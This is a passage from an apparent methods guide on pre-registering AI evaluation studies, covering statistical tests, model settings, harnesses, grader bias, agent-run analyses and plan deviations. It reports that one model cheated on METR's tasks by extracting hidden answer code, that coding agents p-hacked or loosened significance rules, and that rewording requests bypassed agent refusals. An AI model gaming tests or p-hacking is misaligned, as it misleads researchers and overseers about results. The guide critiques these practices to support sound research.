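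Cacioli did not correct for multiple comparisons across the four hypotheses, arguing that each addressed a separate theoretical prediction. That is reasonable for a paper that reports all four and draws a separate conclusion from each, but a correction would be needed if success on any one of them would have supported the same main claim.

### Conditions that share questions

The worked example assumed a different question for every run, but the sycophancy team puts the same 200 questions to both models, with and without the warning. Almost any model will flatter the user on some questions, and comparing answers to the same question removes this variation between questions from the estimate.

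Suppose A gives 60 sycophantic answers without the warning and 40 with it, as before. The team finds that 28 answers changed from sycophantic to not sycophantic and 8 changed the other way. The other 164 were the same both times, so they aren't evidence about the direction of the effect. If the warning did nothing, the 36 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 would have a probability of about 0.001. This is McNemar's test, and Arawjo recommends a version of it for a single comparison of yes-or-no scores on shared items. Comparing the answers question by question reduces the standard error of the 10-point fall from 4.3 points to 2.9. The size of this reduction depends on how consistent the answers to each question are across the two conditions, which the team may not know until it has run a pilot.

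The same idea works for the difference of differences. For each question, the team subtracts B's fall from A's, then divides the mean of the 200 results by their standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by √200. The team doesn't need a separate formula for the correlations, because the standard deviation of the results already accounts for them. A plan can state this procedure in one sentence.

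Repeated runs create the opposite danger. If the team asks 40 questions five times each, it has 200 runs per condition but only 40 questions, and answers to the same question resemble one another. Statisticians call such data clustered. If the team treats the runs as independent, it will usually make the standard error too small and get too many false positives. The simplest cure is to average the five runs first, so that each question again contributes one number. With Q questions and m runs of each, the standard error of the mean effect is

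√[(τ² + s²/m)/Q],

where τ² is the variance of the true effect from question to question and s² is the variance from run to run. More runs shrink only the second term. However many times the team repeats its 40 questions, the standard error can't fall below τ/√40. Runs of a language model are cheap, so a sample sixteen times as large may look easy to get, but the calculation applies in full only if the team also writes sixteen times as many questions. In studies of people the participant usually takes the place of the question, and someone who holds five conversations is still one participant.

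The test of Cacioli's first hypothesis treated the 100 cases in each cell as independent, although they were 20 test items run on five models that differed only in their random starting point. In the weakest cell, 85 cases went in the predicted direction, for a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³. If the five models had always agreed with one another, the evidence would have been 17 items out of 20, for a p-value of 0.001. The cell would still pass, but the assumption of independence would matter more for a result of 60 out of 100, which gives p = 0.03 if the cases are independent and p = 0.25 if they amount to 12 items out of 20.

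## Fixing the choices that AI systems add

The sycophancy team's plan now specifies two models, two system prompts, a test and a decision rule. It does not specify most of the settings that affect a model's answers, or most of the steps that turn those answers into a percentage. Vaccaro lists 31 such choices, from the model version to the rule for discarding odd responses, and many have no obviously correct option.

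### Settings that create or erase an effect

A product name usually covers several versions of a model, and a provider may change how a model behaves without changing its name. Vaccaro's template for registrations therefore asks for the exact identifier and the date of access or, for a model that anyone can download, the exact file and its numerical precision. If the team asked B every question without the warning on Monday and again with it on Thursday, an update on Wednesday would look like an effect of the warning. Alternating between the conditions avoids this.

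A plan can also specify a setting that the service ignores. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked 17 models to assess patients who differed only in race and sex. They tied nearly every hosted model to a single provider so that a request would fail rather than go to a provider that ignored the request's settings. Even so, one provider did not accept random seeds, the numbers that make a model's random choices repeatable. Another service ignored seeds and did not allow its model's reasoning to be turned off. A short pilot reveals such problems before the team registers a setting it can't use.

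Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Suppose that, on some question, model A flatters the user 90% of the time without the warning and 60% with it. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, so model A might flatter the user every time in both conditions, and the 30-point effect would disappear. A higher temperature would reveal the effect, but a team that tries five temperatures and reports the one with the largest effect has made five comparisons.

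The way a team handles refusals can determine the result. Suppose A answers all 200 questions without the warning, and 60 of the answers are sycophantic. With the warning, it refuses 60 questions, and 42 of its 140 answers are sycophantic. If the team drops the refusals, the share is 30% in both conditions and the warning shows no effect. If the team counts a refusal as a non-sycophantic answer, the share falls from 30% to 21%, and the simple test for fresh questions gives p = 0.04. If the team retries each refused question until A answers, the result depends on how many of those later answers are sycophantic.

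All three rules are defensible, so researchers have to pick one in the plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, ask researchers to define a valid output, say what they will do with an invalid one (for example, rerun it once with identical settings and then drop it), and set a rate of invalid outputs above which they will abandon the model.

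Limits on length can produce invalid outputs in one condition and not another. Of the 58,080 responses in Young and Matthews's two studies, 70 were invalid, and all 70 came from models running with reasoning on or at high effort. Most of these models had used all 6,000 of their permitted tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on reasoning before reaching an answer. Young and Matthews found no sign that the failures fell unevenly across patient identities, but with so few failures they could have detected only a large imbalance. If the sycophancy warning made a model reason for longer, a tight limit would cut off more answers in that condition.

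The remaining choices can distort a comparison in similar ways.

| Choice | What the plan fixes | How a late change could alter the warning's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Every message word for word, including any examples | The team rewrites the warning after a weak result and keeps the version that works |
| Harness and tool budget | Memory, tools, number of calls, and what happens to old messages | In a long conversation, a harness that deletes the oldest text first may delete the warning |
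| Output parsing | The format of a valid answer and the code that reads it | A parser that reads only the first line misses corrections further down, and the warning may move them up |
| Grading model | Its version, its prompt, and a rule for disagreements | A new grading prompt counts politeness as flattery, and the warning also makes answers less polite |
| Exclusions | Which questions and runs the team will drop | Dropping questions on which the model never flatters enlarges the fall in percentage points |
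| Model seeds | The seeds, or the number of runs if the model accepts none | The team reruns everything with new seeds and keeps the clearer result |
| Analysis code | The script itself | The team changes how the script handles a question with one missing answer |

A team can register its script by registering the script's hash, a short string that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone edits it. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) did this in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, which tests whether giving a transcription model names and local vocabulary reduces its errors on old cassette interviews. They froze the code as well as the plan so that they could not later change how they computed the registered measures. They also disclosed that they had already scored two recordings with one of the models while writing the script.

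Thomas and colleagues tested whether such settings can produce a false effect. They gave models peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and asked which ones an AI had written. The right answer was presumably none. They tried 11 configurations that varied the instructions, the examples, the sampling settings and whether the model saw one review at a time or ten. They counted a configuration as producing a false effect if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written.

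In a second task, models judged which of two days' food had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half of the 100 pairs, and a false effect was counted if the model chose it in at least 53%. That threshold is low, since a model guessing at random would reach it about three times in ten. The review task is more convincing because nearly every "AI" label there is an error. Seven configurations produced a false effect on one model, but only one did so on the next model released, which is why Thomas and colleagues propose registering studies for models that do not exist yet.

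### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Vaccaro's experiment on anchoring shows how far the choices can move a result. Anchoring occurs when people's numerical estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 versions. For each, she calculated an anchoring index, which is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

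A researcher with these results could report that three models from different families all show human-like anchoring. There are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, before counting the choices of prompt and question, so this agreement would be weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real. The range also exaggerates how much an ordinary study's result would vary, because it runs from the lowest of 2,430 results to the highest, and extremes spread apart as results are added, even if the differences are only noise. Most experimenters would average over the five questions, and that average would vary less. A researcher who searched through the results could have supported nearly any conclusion, but we can't tell from the range how often someone who made one sensible set of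 choices would go wrong.

### Pilots and planned variants

A team needs to try out its prompts before registering them, and Vaccaro's template requires it to state how many versions of the prompt it tried, which models it tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts and registering one is not necessarily wrong, but the researcher may have chosen that prompt because it produced the expected pattern.

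How much this matters depends on what is new in the main study. If the sycophancy team tests its chosen warning on fresh questions, luck in the pilot won't affect the result, and the 5% false-positive rate holds for that warning. If it reuses the pilot's questions at a temperature near zero, the models will largely repeat their earlier answers, so the "confirmatory" test will mostly reproduce the pilot's result. Even with fresh questions, a result for the best of fifteen warnings may not hold for warnings in general.

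The same template requires researchers who test a result across several prompts or models to list every variant beforehand and report every one afterwards. Vaccaro contrasts a team that registers three models and reports all three with one that tests six and reports the three that "worked". If the warning is useless, each model's rate of sycophancy is about as likely to rise as to fall. All three registered models would then show a fall in one study out of eight, while at least three of the six models would show one in about two studies out of three. The plan should also say how the team will combine the variants, such as by averaging them or reporting the worst case.

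Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie about the pilot, but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier, particularly if researchers also share their raw outputs.

### One model, three time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

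| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

The figure that counts cheating as failure is better justified than the others, because METR describes that treatment as its "standard methodology". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also reports it as METR's normal practice, and says that it puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Either of the other treatments would put Sol far ahead, unless someone rescored Opus in the same way.

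Yet METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its rule settled how to score a cheating attempt, but the model made more such attempts than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR also believes that prompt and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may understate what the model can do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. A fuller plan would have specified what to report if cheating exceeded some rate, much as Thomas and colleagues ask researchers to set a rate of invalid outputs at which they would abandon a model.

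### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives all models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

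| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline figure is the best of six, and the two come from different effort levels. That hardly matters when the gap is this wide, but it could decide a close comparison. The harness also affects how much reasoning raises the score. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness and 1.9 points in the Adapter, where scores have almost no room to rise.

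The Standard harness has the longer history. In July 2026, before Astra's results appeared, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised the official harness for discarding a model's private reasoning after every action and deleting the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize announced that it would report scores from both harnesses from then on, but only in the post that gave Astra's scores. The case for the second harness was therefore public before Astra's result, though it came from the company whose model stood to gain.

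ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Adapter to test how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Both are reasonable if each comparison stays within one harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%, and news reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW published the same comparison, but its later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

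### Errors that a plan can leave in place

Fixing the grading model and its prompt in advance does not guarantee that the grades are correct. In an example from Arawjo, a hypothetical researcher had six language models grade real student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. The researcher compared these averages with human ratings of 30 essays per topic and found agreement of 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0.66 is conventionally considered "substantial". The averaged scores differed significantly between topics in an overall test (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairs of topics still differed significantly after Holm's correction. But the corpus also included trained people's ratings of all 860 essays, which showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47).

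The panel had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated essays on another by 0.06. Agreement statistics mainly measure whether graders and people rank individual essays alike, so they can stay high while the grader slightly overrates one condition. With a large sample, that small bias produces a statistically significant difference. The researcher could have pre-registered every step of this analysis and still reported the same false result, now labelled confirmatory. In the sycophancy study, the warning may change the length or tone of answers, and a grader biased by either would record a change in flattery even if flattery stayed the same.

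Arawjo's remedy is to have people rate a random sample in each condition and use it to correct the grader, a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate for a condition is

average grader score for all N answers + average of (human score − grader score) for the n answers that people rated.

The squared standard error is about

(variance of grader scores)/N + (variance of human score − grader score)/n.

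Because n is small, the second term keeps the estimate from looking more precise than the human ratings justify. With 30 human ratings per topic, the model grades added only as much information as 17 more human ratings would have. The corrected test gave p = 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the exercise with 300 different random samples of essays for human rating, the corrected test found a difference in 15 of them (5%). A team can register this correction along with the grading prompt.

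A plan can also leave open something that nobody recognized as a choice. While testing their analysis, Young and Matthews saw one Holm-adjusted p-value move from 0.064 to 0.044 between two runs, though none of the data behind it had changed. Their test repeatedly flips the sign of each case's difference at random and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed average. All the comparisons drew their flips from a single stream of random numbers, so adding another model to the study changed the flips used in the existing comparisons.

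With 10,000 sets of flips, a p-value near 0.007 has a random error of about 0.0008. Holm's method can multiply this error by seven when there are seven comparisons, and the resulting error of about 0.006 is enough to move an adjusted p-value across 0.05. Young and Matthews gave each comparison its own seed and used 200,000 sets of flips, which reduces the error after adjustment to about 0.001. They had not pre-registered the study, and they disclosed that they made this change after seeing interim results. The change did not affect their main conclusion, since none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole study. A plan that uses random resampling should specify the seed and enough draws to make the choice of seed unimportant.

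Cochran and colleagues followed their frozen plan and found no detectable benefit from adding context to the transcription prompt. For one model, the median change in error rate was 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.0. They later reran the transcriptions and found that results varied more between identical runs than between conditions. One transcription per recording and condition was too few to detect an effect of that size. Young and Matthews measured this kind of variation by sending the same prompt with different seeds, and one model's pain rating differed in 35% of the pairs of runs. A team that measures this variation in a pilot can register enough runs to average it out.

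### When an AI agent runs the analysis

Researchers increasingly ask coding agents, AI models that write and run programs, to analyse their data. Thomas and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 which found that autonomous research systems often p-hacked without human direction. People can also ask agents to p-hack. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse experiments that show different users different versions of a product. Some staff asked it to look for any seven-day period with a significant result. In several sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as deleting the days with unfavourable readings. The company now audits completed sessions for searches of this kind. Coding agents sometimes refuse such requests, but Asher and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a request can get around the refusal.

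An agent can distort a conclusion without changing the calculations. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), two agents analysed data repeatedly, in some runs with a belief about the answer added to the prompt. With the belief added, the share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, but both estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no change. The first agent's verdicts did shift. In one run it disregarded the non-significant test that its main analysis required and used a looser rule. In another it raised the significance threshold to include p = 0.10. A team can prevent this by having its registered script, rather than the agent, apply the decision rule.

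Registering a test will not help if the test is wrong. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme data points, ran an ordinary linear regression anyway, and reported a highly significant relationship. A rank-based test, which is less sensitive to extreme values, found none.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) argues that an agent's own caution about p-hacking provides no statistical guarantee. It proposes running the agent again on many random subsets of the data, estimating how much more often the agent selects an analysis when the result looks favourable, and correcting the reported result for that tendency. Gelman and Loken could only infer what a researcher would have done with different data, because a person can't forget one dataset and choose afresh. An agent can start again from the same instructions, so researchers can observe the choices it would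 have made. To use the method, they need to keep the agent's exact version and prompt, and a record of anything they told it during the analysis.

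## Registering the plan, departing from it and checking a paper against it

A plan is good evidence of what a team intended only if outsiders can verify when the team wrote it and that nobody has changed it since. A file in the team's own folder proves neither, because the team can edit both the text and the date.

### Where to lodge the plan

The Open Science Framework (OSF), a free repository for research, stores a dated, read-only copy of each registered plan. Researchers sometimes link instead to an ordinary OSF project page, where they can replace files at any time, so readers should check which one a link opens. AsPredicted also dates and freezes each completed short form, but keeps it private unless the authors release it. A team could therefore file several conflicting forms and release only the one that fits its results. This is harder to hide on OSF, where a registration can be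 embargoed for at most four years before it becomes public. Trial registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov keep earlier versions of each entry, so readers can see whether the primary outcome changed during the trial.

Programmers often commit the plan to a code repository. A commit is a saved snapshot of the files, but its date comes from the author's own computer, and the repository's owner can rewrite its history.

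| Where the plan is | What an outsider can confirm | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| OSF registration | The text and the date OSF received it | Whether data collection had already begun |
| AsPredicted | The text and the date, once released | The same, and whether the team filed other forms |
| Trial registry | The text, the date and every later edit | Analysis choices that the entry leaves out |
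| Commit in the team's repository | The exact text | When the team really wrote it |
| Hash with an independent timestamp | That a file revealed later already existed on that date | The contents, until the team reveals the file |

A hash shows that two files are identical, but not when either was created. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 2,377 student essays and compared them with human graders. Sunkavalli froze the plan in a private record, noted its hash, and logged the time of all 110,571 model calls, each later than the freeze. But the plan was not posted on OSF until 28 August 2026, after data collection had ended. As Sunkavalli acknowledges, the matching hash confirms that the OSF file is the frozen one but not when it was frozen, so readers have to take the author's word for the order of events. Posting the hash on OSF before the first call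 would have taken a few minutes and shown that the plan came first.

Publishing a plan can also spoil an AI evaluation. If the sycophancy team posts its 200 questions, a developer may collect them as training data, and later models will have seen the test. An embargo keeps the questions private for a while. To keep them private indefinitely, the team can put them in a separate file and publish the full plan with only that file's hash. Anyone who later receives the questions in confidence can recompute the hash to confirm that they are the original ones. The team has to keep the file exactly as it was, since saving it in another format can change the hash. If the contents are short enough to guess, the team should also add a random string before hashing, so that an outsider can't discover them by hashing guesses until one matches.

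Leaks of test items are hard to detect afterwards. Sunkavalli gave the models the first 150 words of essays from two public collections and measured how closely they reproduced the rest, using newly generated essays as a baseline. None of the 22 model-collection pairs looked suspicious. However, Sunkavalli calls such probes weak detectors, and one of the collections has been public since 2012.

### A freeze, a registration and a run

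*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes four registered studies of automated prompt search, in which a program rewrites a fixed model's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. The work began with a small model tuned on data about ageing. The fourth study tested whether searching on questions that mostly share one answer produces prompts that make a model give that answer too often. It ran as follows (times in UTC):

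| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 October to 1 November | A pilot runs 12 searches |
| 1 November | Xu and Chen revise the plan and add a comparison suggested by the pilot |
| 3 November, 07:23 | They register the plan, identified by its hash, on OSF |
| 3 November, about 07:27 | They freeze it in a commit to their repository |
| 4 November | They move to a different graphics card, a change the plan allowed once |
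| 4 to 7 November | 60 searches run for 53 hours, then the chosen prompts answer the replication questions and the test questions |

Registering on OSF gave the plan a date that the researchers could not alter, and the commit tied the plan to the code. They kept the registration private until they posted the paper. The questions existed long before the freeze, but Xu and Chen report that no model had answered any of the replication or test questions by then. They added a second freeze partway through their third study. After the searches finished, they recorded the chosen prompts in a commit before running any of those prompts on the test questions, so they could not choose another prompt in response to a poor test score.

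### Plans made after some data exist

Registering before data collection protects the most, because no result can yet influence the conditions, the sample size, the stopping rule or the analysis.

A team can also fix its analysis after collecting the data but before unblinding, while the analysts still don't know which answers came from which condition. Suppose a colleague merges the sycophancy team's 800 answers into one file and removes the labels. The analysts can then decide how to handle garbled or very long answers without knowing which choice would make the warning look more effective. Replacing the labels with codes protects less, since the analysts would still see that one group of answers is less flattering than another and could pick rules that widen the gap. Blinding also fails if the answers reveal the condition, as when a model mentions the warning. It also comes too late to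 prevent someone from stopping data collection at a favourable moment.

A plan made just before analysis protects only the choices still open at that point, and only if nobody has looked at the results. Researchers who work with existing material often can't plan any earlier. Cochran and colleagues used old interview tapes that a volunteer had already transcribed and corrected. Of the 21 cassette sides with corrected transcripts, they dropped two before scoring because the transcripts didn't match the recordings. One transcript covered more audio than its files contained, and the other included material from a different side. They found these faults by comparing files, without looking at error rates, so they could not have chosen the exclusions to favour a result.

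Knowing the results of a pilot or an earlier study does little harm if the new data are fresh. Xu and Chen wrote their third plan after a pattern had appeared in their second study. They disclosed this, and they looked for the pattern in other models and on other questions.

### Plans with branches

Some decisions depend on data the team does not have yet. A staged plan covers these with if-then rules, each stating what the team will measure, the threshold, and what the team will do on either side of it. The measurement should not reveal the result of the comparison the team wants to test.

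The third study by Xu and Chen tested whether prompts found by a search beat the trivial strategy of always giving the most common answer. That question is uninteresting if the model beats the strategy without any search. They therefore ran each of two models on 200 screening questions, kept apart from the test, and treated the later comparison as confirmatory only if the model did no better than the trivial strategy. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the models got 160 and 151 right, against 123 for always answering "yes", so that comparison became descriptive. On a set about the mood of financial news, the models got 111 and 127 right, against 132 for the trivial strategy, so the comparison stayed confirmatory. All four prompts found for that set then beat the trivial strategy by at least 14 points.

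Xu and Chen also required at least 1,000 test questions. Autocast, a set of forecasting questions, had 977, so they kept the minimum and ran Autocast as an exploratory study with no verdicts. The result resembled the pattern they were looking for. The prompts raised accuracy by 7 to 19 points by making the models answer "no" at least 93% of the time, which left accuracy within a point of what always answering "no" would score. Because Xu and Chen had settled Autocast's status before any model answered its questions, they couldn't give it a verdict once the result looked interesting.

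If-then rules also help when accidents happen. During the second study, Xu and Chen's rented computer shut down because the account had run out of money, and they moved the work to another graphics card. Their plan required them to check that a change of card made no difference, so they reran 900 calls for each of three models, got identical outputs and carried on. Sunkavalli lost access to one of the 12 grading models after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it had graded the English ones. Sunkavalli's plan didn't allow substitutes for models whose versions were being compared, so the English part went ahead with 11.

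### Recording a departure

A team that changes its plan before anyone has seen the relevant data can file a dated amendment. Sunkavalli did this once, after outside criticism of the design, and downgraded two hypotheses before computing any result from the main data. A change made after someone has seen the data is a deviation, and the paper should disclose it in enough detail for readers to judge whether the results could have prompted it.

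Suppose the sycophancy team discovers that the user's supposedly mistaken opinion is correct in 12 of its questions. Agreeing with the user on those questions isn't flattery, so the team drops them. A useful log entry would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered | Analyse all 200 questions |
| Done | Analysed 188, leaving out 12 in which the user was right |
| When | 14 May, two days after the last answer arrived |
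| Who had seen what | The colleague who checked the facts had seen the questions but no answers; the analyst had seen the overall result |
| Result as registered | Average fall of 7.0 points (95% interval 2.9 to 11.1) |
| Result as done | Average fall of 7.4 points (95% interval 3.2 to 11.6) |

The last two rows matter most. Here the planned and revised analyses lead to the same conclusion, so a reader needn't worry about the team's motives. If only the revised analysis had given a significant result, the fourth row would matter a great deal, because the person who chose the exclusions had not seen any answers.

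*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) reports both the registered analysis and a changed one, and their results differ. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 medical scenarios in which the right answer conflicts with a language model's safety training. In one, a patient with ten days of Xanax left and no doctor willing to prescribe more asks how to taper off it. The benchmark scores each answer from 0 to 4 for omission harm, meaning how much necessary help it leaves out. The first registered hypothesis was that the median score would exceed 0.5 in each of six models. Gringras planned to exclude empty answers and average the scores within each scenario before testing. The main analysis instead treated every answer as a separate observation and gave empty ones the worst score, 4.

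| | As registered | As run |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One average per scenario | Each answer separately |
| Empty answers | Excluded | Scored 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | p = 0.08 | p = 0.00003 |
| Models that pass | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Both changes made the test easier to pass. Eighteen scenarios contributed five answers per model, and counting these separately makes the sample look larger than it is. Of GPT-5.2's 125 scores, 18 belonged to empty answers, which raised its mean from 0.64 to 1.13. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's empty answers in the main run reached the length limit without producing any text, so they may reflect the test's settings more than any reluctance to help. There is still a case for counting them as harmful, since the person asking gets no help. Gringras lists the hypothesis as supported and gives the registered result in a note, but "supported in five of six models" would be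 more accurate.

Including the same empty answers reverses another result. IatroBench has pairs of scenarios in which a patient and a doctor ask about the same case, and the gap is the patient's omission score minus the doctor's. GPT-5.2's gap is −0.52 with the empty answers and +0.41 when they are excluded, as registered. Seventeen of the 18 empty answers were replies to doctors, so including them makes the model seem to withhold more from doctors than from patients.

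Disclosure can't resolve every discrepancy between a plan and a later analysis. One of Sunkavalli's registered hypotheses was that language models would show a stronger halo effect than trained human graders. The halo effect occurs when a grader's general impression of an essay influences the separate scores for grammar, argument and so on. The measure was the correlation that remained between those scores after a statistical model accounted for the essay's quality. The language models averaged 0.264 and the human graders 0.148, a difference of 0.116, which just exceeded the registered margin of 0.10.

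However, the models' figure came from Portuguese essays and the human one from English essays with a different marking scheme. After a reviewer pointed this out, Sunkavalli collected 7,700 more gradings to compare models and people on the same English essays, and the direction of the difference reversed.

| Essays | Models (median) | Two human graders |
|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
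| English set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The added comparison is fairer but unplanned, and Sunkavalli admits that it might not have been run if the hypothesis had plainly failed. The measure also proved unstable. The human graders scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when analysed alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when analysed together with the models. Sunkavalli reasonably treats the added comparison as the better estimate while leaving the question open until someone registers a comparison on the same essays. Registration had committed the study to a flawed comparison, and its main benefit was that readers could see both results and the order in which they were obtained.

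A plan can be too strict about deviations. In their fourth study, Xu and Chen had committed to recording a hash of every request before the replication stage began. Instead, their code calculated the hashes just before each batch of requests and stored them only on the rented machine. They disclosed this at the time but didn't class it as a deviation. Once the results were in, Codex, a coding agent, pointed out in a review that under their own rules any departure counted as a deviation, and any deviation made every result merely descriptive. Xu and Chen accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers in the report stayed the same, but five of the 12 claims no longer counted as having met the registered criteria.

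They were right to follow the rule, but it was a poor one because it imposes the same penalty for a missing log as for a change of primary outcome. A less scrupulous team would have had a strong reason not to record the lapse. A better plan would specify which departures make a claim no longer confirmatory, such as changes to outcomes, exclusions, tests or sample size, and which the team need only disclose. It should also say whether the text or the code takes precedence when they differ. In their third study, Xu and Chen found that their frozen code put a warning flag on four of 16 searches, while under the written definition none should have been flagged. No verdict depended on the flag, and they reported both counts.

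### How often papers depart silently

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined every article that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a pre-registration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They compared the 27 pre-registered studies in these articles with their plans and sent their findings to the authors for comment. Only two studies followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure, 15 disclosed some and nine disclosed none. Most departures concerned the sample size, the exclusions or the statistical analysis.

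This was a small sample from one journal, at a time when psychologists were new to the practice. The count also includes trivial departures as well as serious ones, so it doesn't follow that 25 of the 27 studies were misleading. But the badge meant that a plan existed, and many readers would have assumed that the authors had followed it.

Medical researchers had registered trials for much longer, and their record was also poor. For *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, comparing the reported outcomes with those in the registry or protocol. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. The team sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the trials. The journals published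 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days.

### Checking a paper

A reader can do a smaller version of the same check.

1. Find the registration and open it. The paper's own summary of the plan is not enough.
2. Compare its date with the start of data collection, and look for pilots and later amendments.
3. Before reading the results, list each registered comparison with its outcome, test and exclusions.
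4. Match each one to a result in the paper or its appendices, and note any changes.
5. Mark the comparisons that have no result.
6. Go through the abstract and conclusion, and look for the registered comparison behind each claim.

IatroBench is a good example because Gringras prints a summary of the registered tests beside the tests as run. Gringras registered the plan before the main run of 3,600 answers. It called for the main grader, Claude Opus 4.6, to score all of them and excluded pilot data. Opus scored only 245 of them, and the other 540 of the 785 scores behind the main results came from a preliminary run. Gringras discloses this, but results that rest largely on pilot data are weaker as tests than the registration date suggests.

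Matching the comparisons gives the following picture.

| Registered | Reported | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between patient and doctor, tested in each model | Significant in three of five models after correction | Yes |
| None | Average gap over five models of 0.38, p = 0.003 | Added, and in the abstract |
| Gap compared between the models with most and least safety training | A description of three response patterns | Test missing |
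| Models include safety-sensitive advice at a different rate from other advice | 72.1% against 69.8%, p = 0.20 | Yes, not supported |
| None | Patients get 13.1 points less of the safety-sensitive advice than doctors, p < 0.0001 | Added, and in the abstract |
| Check the main grader against physicians, and revise its instructions if agreement is low | Not run | Missing |

Two of the abstract's main claims therefore have no registered test. The average gap is close to what the plan covered, and the results for individual models are mostly consistent with it. The 13.1-point result is further from the plan, because the abstract contrasts it with the absence of a clear gap for other advice, and the plan did not include a test of the difference between those two gaps. Gringras did test that difference, and found p = 0.0008 when treating the 40 combinations of scenario pair and model as independent,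 but p = 0.07 when using the eight scenario pairs as the units.

The missing check affects nearly everything else, because Opus supplied the scores for the main results and was also one of the models tested. Two physicians graded 100 answers, but Gringras compared their scores with those of a different grading model. Opus scored only seven of those answers. It gave the seven a mean omission score of 1.43, while the physicians, using a more lenient scoring guide, gave them means of 0.14 and 0.00.

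## Whether registration has made findings more reliable

A plan can expose a problem, such as Gringras's unchecked grader, without preventing it. People in medicine, psychology and economics have compared registered studies with unregistered ones to see whether registering also changes what researchers do. They usually count how many of each report a positive result, meaning a significant effect in the hoped-for direction.

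The share of studies reporting positive results is an indirect measure of reliability. Suppose half of a field's hypotheses are true and every team runs one honest test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Then 40% of all studies will be true positives and 2.5% will be false positives, so 42.5% will be positive and 94% of those will be right. If a field reports positive results far more often than this, either its researchers are very good at guessing which hypotheses are true or something is filtering the results. But the share can also fall because researchers have started testing less promising ideas, in which case the drop would not be evidence of better methods.

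### Clinical trials

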